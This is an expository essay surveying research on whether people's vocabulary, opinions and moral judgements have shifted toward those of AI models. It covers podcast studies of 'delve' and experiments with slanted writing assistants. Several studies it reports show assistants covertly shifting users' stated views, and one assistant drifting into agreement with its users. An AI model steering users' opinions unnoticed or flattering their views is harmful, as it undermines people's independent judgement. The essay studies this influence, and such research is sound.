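A transcript of a conversation shows which words came from the person and which from the model, but no such record exists for a whole population. When a word like "delve" suddenly becomes common in print, models may have written the texts, people may have written them and had a model edit them, or people may have chosen the word unaided. Only in the last case have people themselves moved toward the models, and readers can seldom tell from a finished text which of the three happened.

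### Text that models wrote or edited

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) used a program to check English-language web pages for signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing. The program found such signs on 10 per cent of a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, and on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It also flagged about 1 per cent of pages collected before ChatGPT existed, so it sometimes misjudges human text. Pew notes that pages behind a paywall or login are probably under-represented.

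Scientists also use language models heavily, according to estimates collected in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). One estimate, based on words that had become unexpectedly common, is that a language model had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. By September 2024, models had modified an estimated 22 per cent of the text in computer science papers and 9 per cent in mathematics papers.

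Neither kind of figure separates writing from editing or shows that anyone's own vocabulary has changed. An author who leaves "intricate" in an abstract edited by AI has accepted the word but didn't think of it. Still, text written or edited by AI changes what people read. Bestvater and colleagues found that, on web pages published since ChatGPT's release, a set of words typical of AI rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026.

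Other counts of written words have the same ambiguity. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports growth of over 3,000 per cent in the use of many AI-associated terms in science and engineering. Papers that contain one of these terms are also much more likely than before to contain others. Either models revising whole passages or writers who had absorbed the models' style would produce this clustering.

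*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news writing from 2020–2021 with news writing from 2023–2024. The words that models overuse became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their frequency rose by 15 per cent on average, while that of comparison words fell by 4.5 per cent. Some of the increase may come from journalists using models to write.

### From writing to speech

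Speech is better evidence than writing because people usually talk without a model's help. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared more than 30,000 abstracts from machine-learning conferences with about 1,000 talks from the same conferences. They tracked eight words that ChatGPT favours, including "significant", "crucial" and "additionally". The combined frequency of these words rose in both the abstracts and the talks, though less in the talks. Few other groups of equally common words changed as much.

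However, conference talks are often close to written text, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that speakers may have used a model to prepare their slides or script. The same doubt applies to the 360,445 academic talks on YouTube in which Yakura and colleagues found a rise in "delve". They therefore turned to podcasts for the July 2026 version of their study, because podcast speakers mostly choose their words as they speak.

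### How the podcast study works

The researchers first had to identify the words that ChatGPT favours. They took human-written scientific abstracts, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo polish, improve or clarify them, and counted how many abstracts contained each word before and after. If *p* is the share of abstracts that contain a word, the word's GPT score is roughly

ln[*p*(edited) / (1 − *p*(edited))] − ln[*p*(original) / (1 − *p*(original))].

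If a word appears in 1 of 100 original abstracts and in 20 of the 100 edited versions, its odds rise from 1:99 to 20:80, or about 25 times. The word's score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 3.2. The score for "delve" was above 4, so editing multiplied its odds by more than 50. Nobody knows exactly which models and instructions people used, so the published score is the median over many possible mixtures of them.

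Yakura and colleagues estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. They used the synthetic control method, which combines several unaffected cases into a stand-in for the affected one. Economists have used it to estimate, for example, how a tobacco-control programme affected smoking in California. Here the cases are words, and the stand-in for "delve" is a weighted mixture of "arc" (24 per cent), "dose" (20), "convey" (16), "trauma" (12), "Mars" (11) and a few others. These words have little to do with delving, but the mixture closely matched the frequency of "delve" in podcasts over the six years before ChatGPT's release. If the mixture later predicts 100 episodes containing "delve" in a month and there are actually 144, the word is 44 per cent above its counterfactual.

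The method fails if ChatGPT also changed the use of the words in the mixture. Someone who starts saying "delve" may say "explore" less, so "explore" would be a poor choice for the mixture. The researchers excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to each word they studied, along with words that ChatGPT clearly overuses or underuses. They concede that ChatGPT could still have affected the remaining words. If it did, the gap would still show that people's use of favoured words had changed relative to neutral ones, but its size would be less certain.

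### More "delve" in podcasts

The main analysis covers 737,083 hours of talk from 824,634 English-language episodes. The table shows how far use of "delve" was above or below its counterfactual in two six-month periods, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The first period is months 13 to 18 after ChatGPT's release.

| Podcasts | December 2023 to May 2024 | November 2025 to April 2026 |
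|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| General sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

To test whether the rise of "delve" in science and technology podcasts could be chance, the researchers built a stand-in for each of 100 other words and measured how far off its prediction was after ChatGPT's release. None was as far off as the prediction for "delve", a result with about a 1 in 101 probability of occurring by chance. The evidence is weaker for education and business podcasts, and there was no clear rise in sports podcasts or in the general sample. The change was therefore strongest among people who talk about science and technology, who had probably read the most AI text.

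The use of words other than "delve" also shifted after ChatGPT's release. Yakura and colleagues ranked 3,535 words by GPT score and looked at the top 1 per cent, or 36 words. Relative to their counterfactuals, the trend turned upward for 28 words, clearly so for 13, and downward for the other eight, clearly so for two. Words such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their counterfactuals.

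The typical change was modest. On average, the 36 words began growing about 7 per cent a year faster than before, relative to their counterfactuals. Yakura and colleagues also report that the median word peaked at about 50 per cent above its counterfactual, but that figure reflects only the highest point each word reached. The average effect shrank quickly further down the ranking and was less than half as large for the top tenth of words.

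*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) describes a smaller study of unscripted podcast talk, with about 11 million words from before ChatGPT's release and about 11 million from after. The study looked at 34 words that earlier work had linked to AI and, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found the same convergence. All 34 words had become more common since 2022, and some may have done so for other reasons. Yakura and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting words based on how the models use them, regardless of whether the words had become more common.

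### Could something else explain it?

A model may have written the scripts that some podcasters read from. To exclude scripted episodes, Yakura and colleagues kept only those with at least two speakers taking turns. They also trained a program to recognise spontaneous speech, using 399 episodes that human listeners had rated for hesitations, repetitions and filler words. The program was right about 90 per cent of the time.

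The researchers applied this check only to the middle of each episode, but their word counts appear to cover the whole recording, since the average episode in the analysis is about 54 minutes long. A host who read out an introduction promising to "delve into" a topic, then chatted freely for an hour, would pass the check and still add to the count. Guests may also have prepared their answers with ChatGPT. The smaller study seems open to the same objection, because its researchers listened to only one episode of each podcast.

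Changes in topic could also explain shifts in word use. Yakura and colleagues found such effects among the biggest shifts of any kind. "Pandemic" and "vaccine" fell as COVID-19 left the news, and "gpu" and "python" rose with interest in machine learning. But "gpu" and "python" have middling GPT scores, and no topic in the news would obviously lead people to say "boast" or "meticulous". They also used a language model to discard irrelevant senses, so that mentions of Taylor Swift would not count as uses of the adjective "swift".

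Topical talk about the word "delve" itself is harder to rule out. "Delve" became notorious as a ChatGPT word in the spring of 2024, within the period in which its use was 44 per cent above the counterfactual. Technology podcasters who discussed the word or joked about it would have contributed to that figure. This can't account for the less famous words, and the result for the top 1 per cent barely changes when "delve" is left out. The rise is also about the same without the ten channels that used "delve" most, so a few enthusiasts aren't responsible for it.

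Yakura and colleagues found that the trend in the use of 36 words jumped, on average, at ChatGPT's release. When they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, the average change was close to zero. The p-value was about 0.034, the smallest possible with 28 comparisons. This is evidence against the rival explanation that matters most for the direction of convergence. Models learn from human text, so people might already have been moving toward these words, and the models could have picked up the fashion early and amplified it.

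So a steady trend can't explain the rise. Something else that began in late 2022 could in principle, but only if it favoured the same words as ChatGPT. The podcasts also don't show how the words reached the speakers. A speaker might have picked up "meticulous" from ChatGPT, a web page that a model wrote, or another podcaster. All three would count as people moving toward the models, although only the first requires the speaker to use one.

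### A chatbot's words become one's own

The picture-guessing experiment described earlier tested whether people pick up words directly from a chatbot, and they kept most of its wording after a three-minute break. The researchers randomly chose which word of each pair the chatbot would use, so the existing popularity of "mug" cannot explain why people who had heard "mug" said it more often.

Only 15 of the 496 participants (3 per cent) had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. When the researchers showed participants pictures and asked which of the two words they preferred, they picked the chatbot's word 63 per cent of the time. This preference was weaker than the one in their speech, and part of the effect on speech may have come from recently heard words coming to mind more easily.

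The experiment used pairs of everyday synonyms, such as "couch" and "sofa", chosen so that neither sounded more formal than the other. Few people would think less of a speaker for switching between them. "Delve" and "meticulous" are more conspicuous, which could make them more attractive or more embarrassing to use. Participants also encountered each word four times in one short session, while a podcaster's exposure to "meticulous" is spread over months. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change people's wording without their noticing, but not how much of the podcast trend came about this way.

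### The rise and fall of "delve"

The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. By early 2026 it was below the counterfactual in all five groups of podcasts, though the shortfall was statistically clear only in the general sample, which had never shown a clear rise. Speakers in that sample may have been avoiding a word they had hardly taken up, but a counterfactual is also less reliable more than three years after the release.

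The fall began earlier in scientific abstracts. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, analysed about 1.3 million papers from an online archive and found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024. This was before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, although other researchers had attributed the decline to that model. Geng and Trotta argue that authors were reacting to lists, published in March and April, of words that ChatGPT overuses. Use of "significant", which was already common and had attracted less attention as an AI word, kept rising.

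This doesn't mean that researchers had stopped using AI. When Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o mini to revise abstracts and told it to avoid four notorious words, those words became less common in its output. A researcher can give the same instruction, or delete the words afterwards, and still leave most of the model's phrasing in place. "Is" and "are", which ChatGPT tends to remove, have kept declining in abstracts. The fall of "delve" in writing therefore shows that people were editing the models' output, whereas podcasters had to avoid the word in their own speech.

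Newer models also use "delve" less. When GPT-3.5 Turbo revised abstracts, it multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380, compared with about 100 for GPT-4 Turbo and 40 for GPT-4o. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used the word slightly less often than the original abstracts did and no longer overused most of the other signature words. Yakura and colleagues interpret this as OpenAI reacting to the attention, but the figures are evidence only that the models changed.

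Lower exposure to "delve" probably explains part of its fall in speech, since the free version of ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o at the end of May 2024. But GPT-4o still used the word far more than people did. If speakers had kept following the model, their usage should have stayed somewhat above the old level until GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. People had also moved only slightly toward models that greatly overused the word, so it would be odd for them to fully match a model that slightly underused it. Some speakers were probably avoiding the word on purpose.

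The models closed most of the gap between their use of "delve" and people's. At their peak, science and technology podcasters used the word about 44 per cent more than expected, while the models had multiplied its odds by 40 or more. The two figures come from different kinds of language, so they don't give an exact share of the gap closed, but the difference between them is very large. By 2026 both sides had come back down, and any match between them came mainly from newer models using the word less. The models have also largely stopped overusing words like "showcase" and "meticulous", but podcasters still say them more than expected.

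The episode also doesn't fit a coordination game. Once listeners take "delve" as a sign of AI, a person who doesn't want to sound like a chatbot does better to avoid the word, but developers who want their models to sound natural still want them to match people. Game theorists call this "matching pennies", after a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The game has no stable pair of choices, because one player always has a reason to switch. People drop a word, developers make their models drop it too, and the word gradually stops being a sign of AI, so people may take it up again.

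People can deliberately avoid only the words they recognise as a model's. Hardly anyone in the experiment noticed the chatbot's choice between "couch" and "sofa", and few readers would suspect an abstract because it says "significant". People's language might therefore keep moving toward the models' in ways they don't notice, even as they avoid the few words that become well known. Being recognised may also harm some people more than others. Yakura and colleagues point out that models help non-native speakers write formal English, but that words like "delve" could now make these speakers seem less competent.

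### Carry-over to talk between people

A word learned from a chatbot affects other people only if the learner keeps using it with them, as the hub model described earlier assumes. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) tested this assumption in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, where they describe AI's influence on groups as a "social forcefield". In their first study, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer customers' complaints. The researchers had secretly instructed it to be either warm and empathetic or formal, so some participants often saw "sorry" and others often saw "regarding". Each participant then talked about the task for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used.

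People who have worked on the same task will share many words anyway, so Riedl and colleagues compared each participant's speech both with the words their own chatbot had used and with the words a participant in the other group had seen. On average, an utterance contained 3.00 words from the participant's own chatbot and 2.79 from the other. The difference is statistically significant but small, about one extra word in every five utterances. Some of it may reflect the content of participants' advice more than their vocabulary, because the interviewer asked how a team should answer complaints, and someone whose chatbot kept apologising might well recommend an apology.

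In the second study, 20 teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a puzzle full of unfamiliar symbols. At set times they heard recorded hints from an "AI" assistant. After a hint, teams' use of the assistant's terms for the main parts of the puzzle rose by 6 percentage points relative to their use of the assistant's terms for things the hint hadn't mentioned. The rise was 15 points when the hints were useful and the voice sounded human, and close to zero when the hints were useless and the voice sounded robotic.

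The assistant was a recording, so only the people could adapt. They also had good reason to, since the symbols had no standard names and everyone on the team had just heard the same name. No team heard the same hints from a source it believed to be human, so the study can't show whether AI has any special influence. The study does show that team members can pick up a term from a machine and then use it with one another.

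### Does variety shrink?

If many people take their words from a few models, they might all end up talking and writing alike. Yakura and colleagues raised this concern but didn't measure variety in word choice, and a rise in words typical of the models doesn't necessarily reduce it. Suppose people say "delve" 5 per cent of the time and "explore" the other 95. Two speakers picked at random will choose different words 9.5 per cent of the time. If "delve" rises to 10 per cent, they will differ 18 per cent of the time, so variety has increased. Variety would fall below its original level only if "delve" rose above 95 per cent.

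The podcasts provide some evidence against a loss of variety in vocabulary. Words that ChatGPT tends not to use did not become less common in speech, as they should have if speakers were replacing them with words it uses often. So far, people seem to have added a few words without clearly giving others up. This test covers only individual words, so it would miss a loss of variety in sentence structure or in how people organise an argument.

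Differences between groups can shrink even while each group's own vocabulary grows. Geng and Trotta found that words more typical of computer science abstracts had also become more common in other disciplines. On the web, use of the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction nearly tripled between 2023 and 2026, though Bestvater and colleagues note that it is still fairly rare. Models may have written or edited the text in both studies, so the results show that writing has become more alike in some respects, but they don't establish that the people producing it have become more alike.

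In a 2023 experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, people wrote argumentative essays either alone or with suggestions from a language model. Essays written with a model trained on human feedback were more similar to one another than essays written alone, mainly because of the text the model supplied. The text people typed themselves was as varied as in the essays written alone. The experiment measured people's writing only while they were using the model, so it doesn't show how years of such help might affect the way they write alone.

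## Have people's opinions and values moved toward the models?

People who use a writing assistant may come to share the opinions in its suggestions. Suppose someone is writing an essay about standardised testing in schools, and the assistant keeps suggesting sentences in favour of it. If she says in a survey ten minutes later that she supports testing, she has stated an opinion, but perhaps only because the essay is fresh in her mind. If she still supports testing a month later, her attitude has changed. Her values may still be the same, because she may have always cared about fairness and now think that tests are fair. If her values had changed, she would judge by different standards, so the change should last and affect her answers to questions she never discussed with the assistant.

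Most experiments so far measure opinions stated at the end of one session. A few follow people's attitudes for two weeks or more, and none clearly shows a change in values.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue their text. For half of these people, the researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

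People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the side it favoured as people who wrote alone. The model had written part of the text, so this difference is little evidence on its own that their opinions had changed. But the difference also appeared in a survey afterwards, which people answered without the assistant's suggestions. Of those whose assistant favoured social media, 45 per cent said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. Here it was 0.22, which would put the average person in the assisted group at about the 59th percentile of those who wrote alone. The assistant that criticised social media had a similar effect in the opposite direction (*d* = 0.19).

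Few participants noticed the slant. Ten per cent of those who probably agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who probably disagreed. Participants' prior opinions are uncertain because Jakesch and colleagues asked about them only after the task, and even those answers leaned toward the assistant's side.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later ran two experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Those given suggestions favouring it ended up nearly half a point more favourable, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. In the other, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death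 penalty, voting by people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a slanted assistant moved toward the position it was slanted toward, and the control group didn't move.

This is clear evidence about who moved toward whom, since the researchers knew each person's starting opinion and had set the model's slant. But it only covers stated opinions. The researchers waited weeks before the writing task rather than after it, so they didn't test whether any change lasted that long.

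Most participants again thought the suggestions were balanced. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift.

### Indian and American writers

In those experiments the researchers chose the model's opinions, but Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied an assistant that nobody had told to take a side. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some people in each group wrote alone, and others got short suggestions from GPT-4o. The model often suggested pizza or sushi as the favourite food and Christmas as the favourite festival.

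When an AI assistant suggested text, Indians wrote more like Americans, even about their own food and festivals. On average, 53 per cent of Indian participants' text came from the assistant, compared with 42 per cent of Americans' text. Both groups finished about a third faster with suggestions, but Indians saved less effort than Americans with each suggestion they accepted, and they edited suggestions in slightly more tasks.

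The essays became more alike, but as with abstracts edited by AI, that doesn't mean the writers did. Someone who accepts the suggestion "pizza" has at most stated a preference. Agarwal and colleagues also surveyed participants on ten basic values, such as tradition and conformity, and the Indians and Americans differed on eight. They included the survey to confirm that the two groups had different cultures. A comparison of the Indians who wrote with and without AI would need many more than 60 people to detect a small change in values.

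### Judgements that drift

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a bias from people to an AI and back. Fifty people saw sets of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people said "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers said "sad" 65 per cent of the time.

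The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Suppose the answers were random, with 53 per cent of them "sad". A program that always answered "sad" would match 53 per cent of them, and no other rule would do better. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on answers of this kind, it classified every case as "sad". Chains of learners who always adopt the most probable language exaggerate their prior for a similar reason.

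A new group then judged faces, seeing the network's answer only after giving their own. Their answers still gradually shifted toward "sad", so they weren't simply copying the network. The table shows this result and those of two other experiments. In one, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right, alongside a program that overestimated it. In the other, people saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, then chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager.

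| Task | People before | AI | People after | Original gap closed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging faces "sad" | 49.9% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 41% |
| Overestimating rightward dots | 0.6 points | 25 points | 2.7 points | 8% |
| Choosing a white man as the likeliest manager | 32.4% | 85% | 38.2% | 11% |

The figure for faces is an average over 300 judgements. In the last fifty, people said "sad" 61 per cent of the time, which closed about three-quarters of the gap. The AI systems did not adapt during these sessions, so all the convergence came from people. Nobody trained a new network on the final group's answers, so the experiment shows only one turn of the feedback loop.

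The bias didn't grow when people replaced the network throughout. When Glickman and Sharot swapped the labels, people picked up less of the network's bias if they believed its answers came from a person, and they also picked up some bias from human answers labelled as an AI's. Participants may have assumed that an AI would be better at the task, which would make it reasonable to learn from one. In the dot task, an accurate program made people's estimates more accurate. Glickman and Sharot say they don't know whether the biases last, so these results are evidence about opinions stated during a session.

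### Moral advice with and without reasons

People also follow an AI's advice on moral questions, which have no answer key. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five others. Participants first read advice from ChatGPT. When it recommended pushing and gave an argument, 70 per cent said that pushing was right, compared with 27 per cent when it argued against. Removing the argument did not significantly change these figures (77 and 23 per cent). The results were similar when the researchers attributed the same text to a "moral advisor".

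Everyone received advice, so the experiment measures how far apart people advised in opposite directions ended up, not how far either group moved from its own view. Participants also read the advice without discussing it. ChatGPT wrote the advice in December 2022, but by the time of the paper, ChatGPT recognised the dilemma and no longer took a side.

In another experiment, a language model generated arguments against the answers people had already given. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that 32 per cent of participants reversed their judgement in the version of the trolley problem with a switch, and 37 per cent in the version with a bridge. Some people change their answers to hard dilemmas just because they are asked again, so the model's arguments may not explain every reversal.

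### Attitudes after two weeks

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such shifts last. Its 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas and, a week later, discussed them with one of two chatbots built on GPT-4o. One chatbot reasoned from moral rules and the other from consequences. Two weeks after the discussion, participants judged the dilemmas again by themselves.

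In half the dilemmas, harming someone produces a better outcome overall, and in the other half it doesn't. This makes it possible to estimate two tendencies separately, by a method called process dissociation. Let *U* be the probability that a person decides by consequences, and *D* the probability that she rejects the harm on principle when she doesn't decide by consequences. When the harm doesn't pay, both ways of thinking lead her to reject it, so

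P(reject) = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*.

When it does pay, only principle leads her to reject it, so

P(reject) = (1 − *U*)*D*.

*U* is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the harm outweighs the benefit, minus the share she rejects when the benefit outweighs the harm. *D* is the second share divided by 1 − *U*. If she rejects nine in ten of the first kind and six in ten of the second, *U* is 0.3 and *D* is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. If she later rejects only three in ten of the second kind, *U* doubles to 0.6 but *D* falls only to 0.75, so most of the change is in *U*, the weight she gives to consequences.

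Each chatbot raised the tendency it had argued for and barely changed the other. The two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on principle and 0.98 on consequences immediately after the discussions, and by 0.53 and 0.73 two weeks later. Lyu and colleagues call this decay slight, but the gap shrank by about two-fifths on principle and a quarter on consequences. The study had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change in people's answers could have come from repeating the dilemmas, though that wouldn't explain why two randomly chosen groups moved apart.

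*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence for lasting change. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. Forty-seven returned about two weeks later. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Where it had argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 people, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 at the follow-up.

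The chatbot always argued for leniency when a rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people repeat them, so some movement in the direction the chatbot argued was likely even without it. The control ratings barely changed, but they averaged about 5.5, so high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues say further analyses rule this explanation out. They also say the effect grew over the two weeks, though the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given right after the conversation.

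The longest follow-up concerns beliefs about facts. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) reports a 2024 finding by Thomas Costello and colleagues that short dialogues with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. This change of attitude doesn't require a change in values, since a person can stop believing a conspiracy theory and still care about the same things.

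### Do people come to value different things?

The two-week studies asked people about the same cases they had discussed with the chatbot, so participants might have remembered a good argument about one case without judging other cases differently. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, people's views on how severely to punish the same acts changed only inconsistently, which would be odd if their moral standards had changed. The researchers point out, however, that they had instructed the chatbot to try to change only people's ratings of how immoral the acts were.

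A second experiment by Lyu and colleagues comes closer to measuring values because it asked about issues the chatbots hadn't discussed. Its 274 American participants judged the dilemmas, some of them without a chatbot, and then said whether they would vote for 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation, legal abortion and limits on gun ownership. The researchers estimated that the rule-based chatbot made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies by making them more principled. The chatbot that reasoned from consequences had no such effect.

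People answered these questions in the same session, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. The estimate also relies on a link between giving principled answers and opposing the policies. The researchers only observed this link, so another factor, such as religion, could explain both. Since the 11 policies cut across political lines, people may simply have become more reluctant to approve anything new.

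People can also change in lasting ways without moving toward an AI. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes research at Washington University in which people rejected unfair offers more often when they thought their choices would train an AI. The researchers say that the participants kept rejecting such offers later, when no AI was involved. The participants wanted to teach the AI fairness, and it had no view of its own for them to adopt.

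No known study follows a population's values over years of AI use, or follows ordinary users of an ordinary assistant. Participants in these experiments were recruited to do a set task, and in most cases the researchers chose which way the AI would push them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* suggests that a biased model with many users could sway a whole population's position on a policy. The experiments make that conceivable but don't show that it has happened.

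### Persuasion, convenience and coordination

People could come to agree with a model because its arguments persuade them, because accepting its suggestions saves effort, or because they take its answer as a sign of what other people think and want to match them. Only the last reason would make opinion a coordination game like the one with the cup and the mug. That reason fits a question like how an email to a boss should sound, where a person benefits from knowing what colleagues expect, better than a question like fracking, where a person gains little by agreeing with strangers.

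People write what the assistant suggests partly because it is convenient. Jakesch and colleagues scored each post from −1, for "social media is bad", to 1, for "social media is good". The assistant shifted the score by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Some of that difference may arise because fast writers had weaker opinions to begin with. But convenience can't easily explain the later surveys, where agreeing with the assistant saved no effort. In the experiment on standardised testing, opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of people who accepted no suggestions.

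Persuasion by argument doesn't fully explain the results either. Some participants in that experiment read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without its help, and their opinions shifted less. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, people's posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the opening sentence, whereas someone being persuaded would more typically shift gradually. Krügel and colleagues found that advice influenced people just as much without an argument. They suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it, which is closer to convenience than to persuasion.

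Williams-Ceci favours the explanation that writing itself changes the writer. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their opinion to be consistent with it. She told Dolan that the experiments couldn't identify the exact process. The longer discussions, such as those about moral dilemmas and conspiracy theories, seem more like persuasion, because people exchanged arguments with the AI and the effects lasted for weeks.

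None of these experiments tests for coordination, because none deliberately varied what participants thought other people believed. Glickman and Sharot's labels come closest, but participants followed a source labelled "AI" more readily than one labelled "person", which suggests they wanted a competent judge rather than someone to match. A better test would tell some participants that nearly everyone uses the same assistant and others that theirs is unique, then ask both groups what they think most people believe. If people were trying to match one another, the assistant should influence the first group more, and participants' opinions should follow changes in their guesses about what most people believe. Until someone runs such a test, the spread of a word like "delve" is poor evidence about how opinions would spread.

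### Where people resist and models give way

The shifts in opinion are often small. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately used a strongly slanted model on a topic where few people have entrenched views, and still only ten more people in a hundred said that social media was good.

People were also more resistant to ChatGPT's arguments against their misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. This seems to conflict with Williams-Ceci and colleagues' study, in which warnings about the assistant's slant failed. Perhaps being told that an assistant is slanted matters less than believing it is on the opposing political side, or perhaps people are more guarded with a chatbot that openly argues than with one that finishes their sentences.

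*Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* found that after an AI had corrected misinformation, people's belief in it still closely followed their earlier stance on the issue. Participants expected the fact checker to be right only about 70 per cent of the time, so they could easily justify ignoring it. The finding shows that the AI didn't override people's prior views, but it may still have reduced their belief in the misinformation. If it had reduced everyone's belief equally, the same people would still have been the most convinced.

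The model may also move toward the person first. When Jakesch and colleagues tested their assistant, it began to agree with participants who argued strongly for the other side. To stop this, they had to insert a hidden reminder of the assistant's opinion before the writer's latest sentence. The assistant in Agarwal and colleagues' study also switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context. An ordinary assistant, without such a reminder, may therefore adopt a user's firmly stated view, leaving her little reason to change it.

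An assistant that agrees with its user could still affect her values by holding them in place. Tomašev and colleagues explore this in a mathematical model that treats social norms as solutions to coordination problems. Let *V* stand for the user's values, *M* for her assistant's picture of them, and *E* for the values that would best suit current conditions. Leaving out chance and the influence of other people, each step changes them as follows:

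*V*′ = *V* + α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

*M*′ = *M* + λ(*V* − *M*).

α is how strongly the assistant pulls on the user, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her, and *w* is how fast she learns from experience. Without the term in *E*, these equations match the ones for the person and the machine that adjusted their use of "cup", with α and λ as the two speeds of adjustment.

Now suppose that conditions change steadily, by *v* each step. In the long run everything moves at that speed, so the second equation gives *V* − *M* = *v*/λ, which means that the assistant's picture is always somewhat out of date. Putting this into the first equation gives

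*E* − *V* = (*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ).

Without an assistant, the user would trail behind conditions by *v*/*w*. With an assistant whose pull on her, α, is 0.1 and whose update rate, λ, is 0.02, she trails six times as far behind, because the assistant keeps drawing her back toward what she used to value. If it updates faster, with λ at 0.5, she trails only 1.2 times as far. The assistant has no values of its own in this model, so she converges only on her own past values. Tomašev and colleagues assume the strength of the pull instead of measuring it, and two-week experiments can't measure how strong it would be over years of use.

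## How can one tell whether the models or the people moved?

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI did not carry changes over between sessions, so any lasting movement had to come from people. Outside the laboratory, developers replace their models every few months and try to make each version suit people better. When a new version fits its users better than the last, the model may have improved, or the users may have grown used to earlier versions.

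### How models move between versions

Human ratings are one of the main things that move a model toward people. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of a model's answers to the same prompt, and the developer combines the rankings when there is more than one judge, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains. The developer then trains a second program to predict the rankings and adjusts the model until its answers score well with that program. Some newer methods skip the second program and train on the rankings directly.

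Training of this kind moves a model toward what people approve of, which may not be how they behave. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can make a model less human-like even when all the preferences and example answers come from people. Suppose people usually answer a certain kind of question in two sentences but prefer a longer answer when they ask it themselves. A model that starts out writing as people do will shift toward longer answers as it trains on their preferences. Yuan and colleagues found that the model assigned lower probability to human answers as the weight on preferences grew, whatever the direction of the preferences. Any claim that a model has moved "toward people" therefore needs to specify whether it moved toward the answers they prefer or the way they talk.

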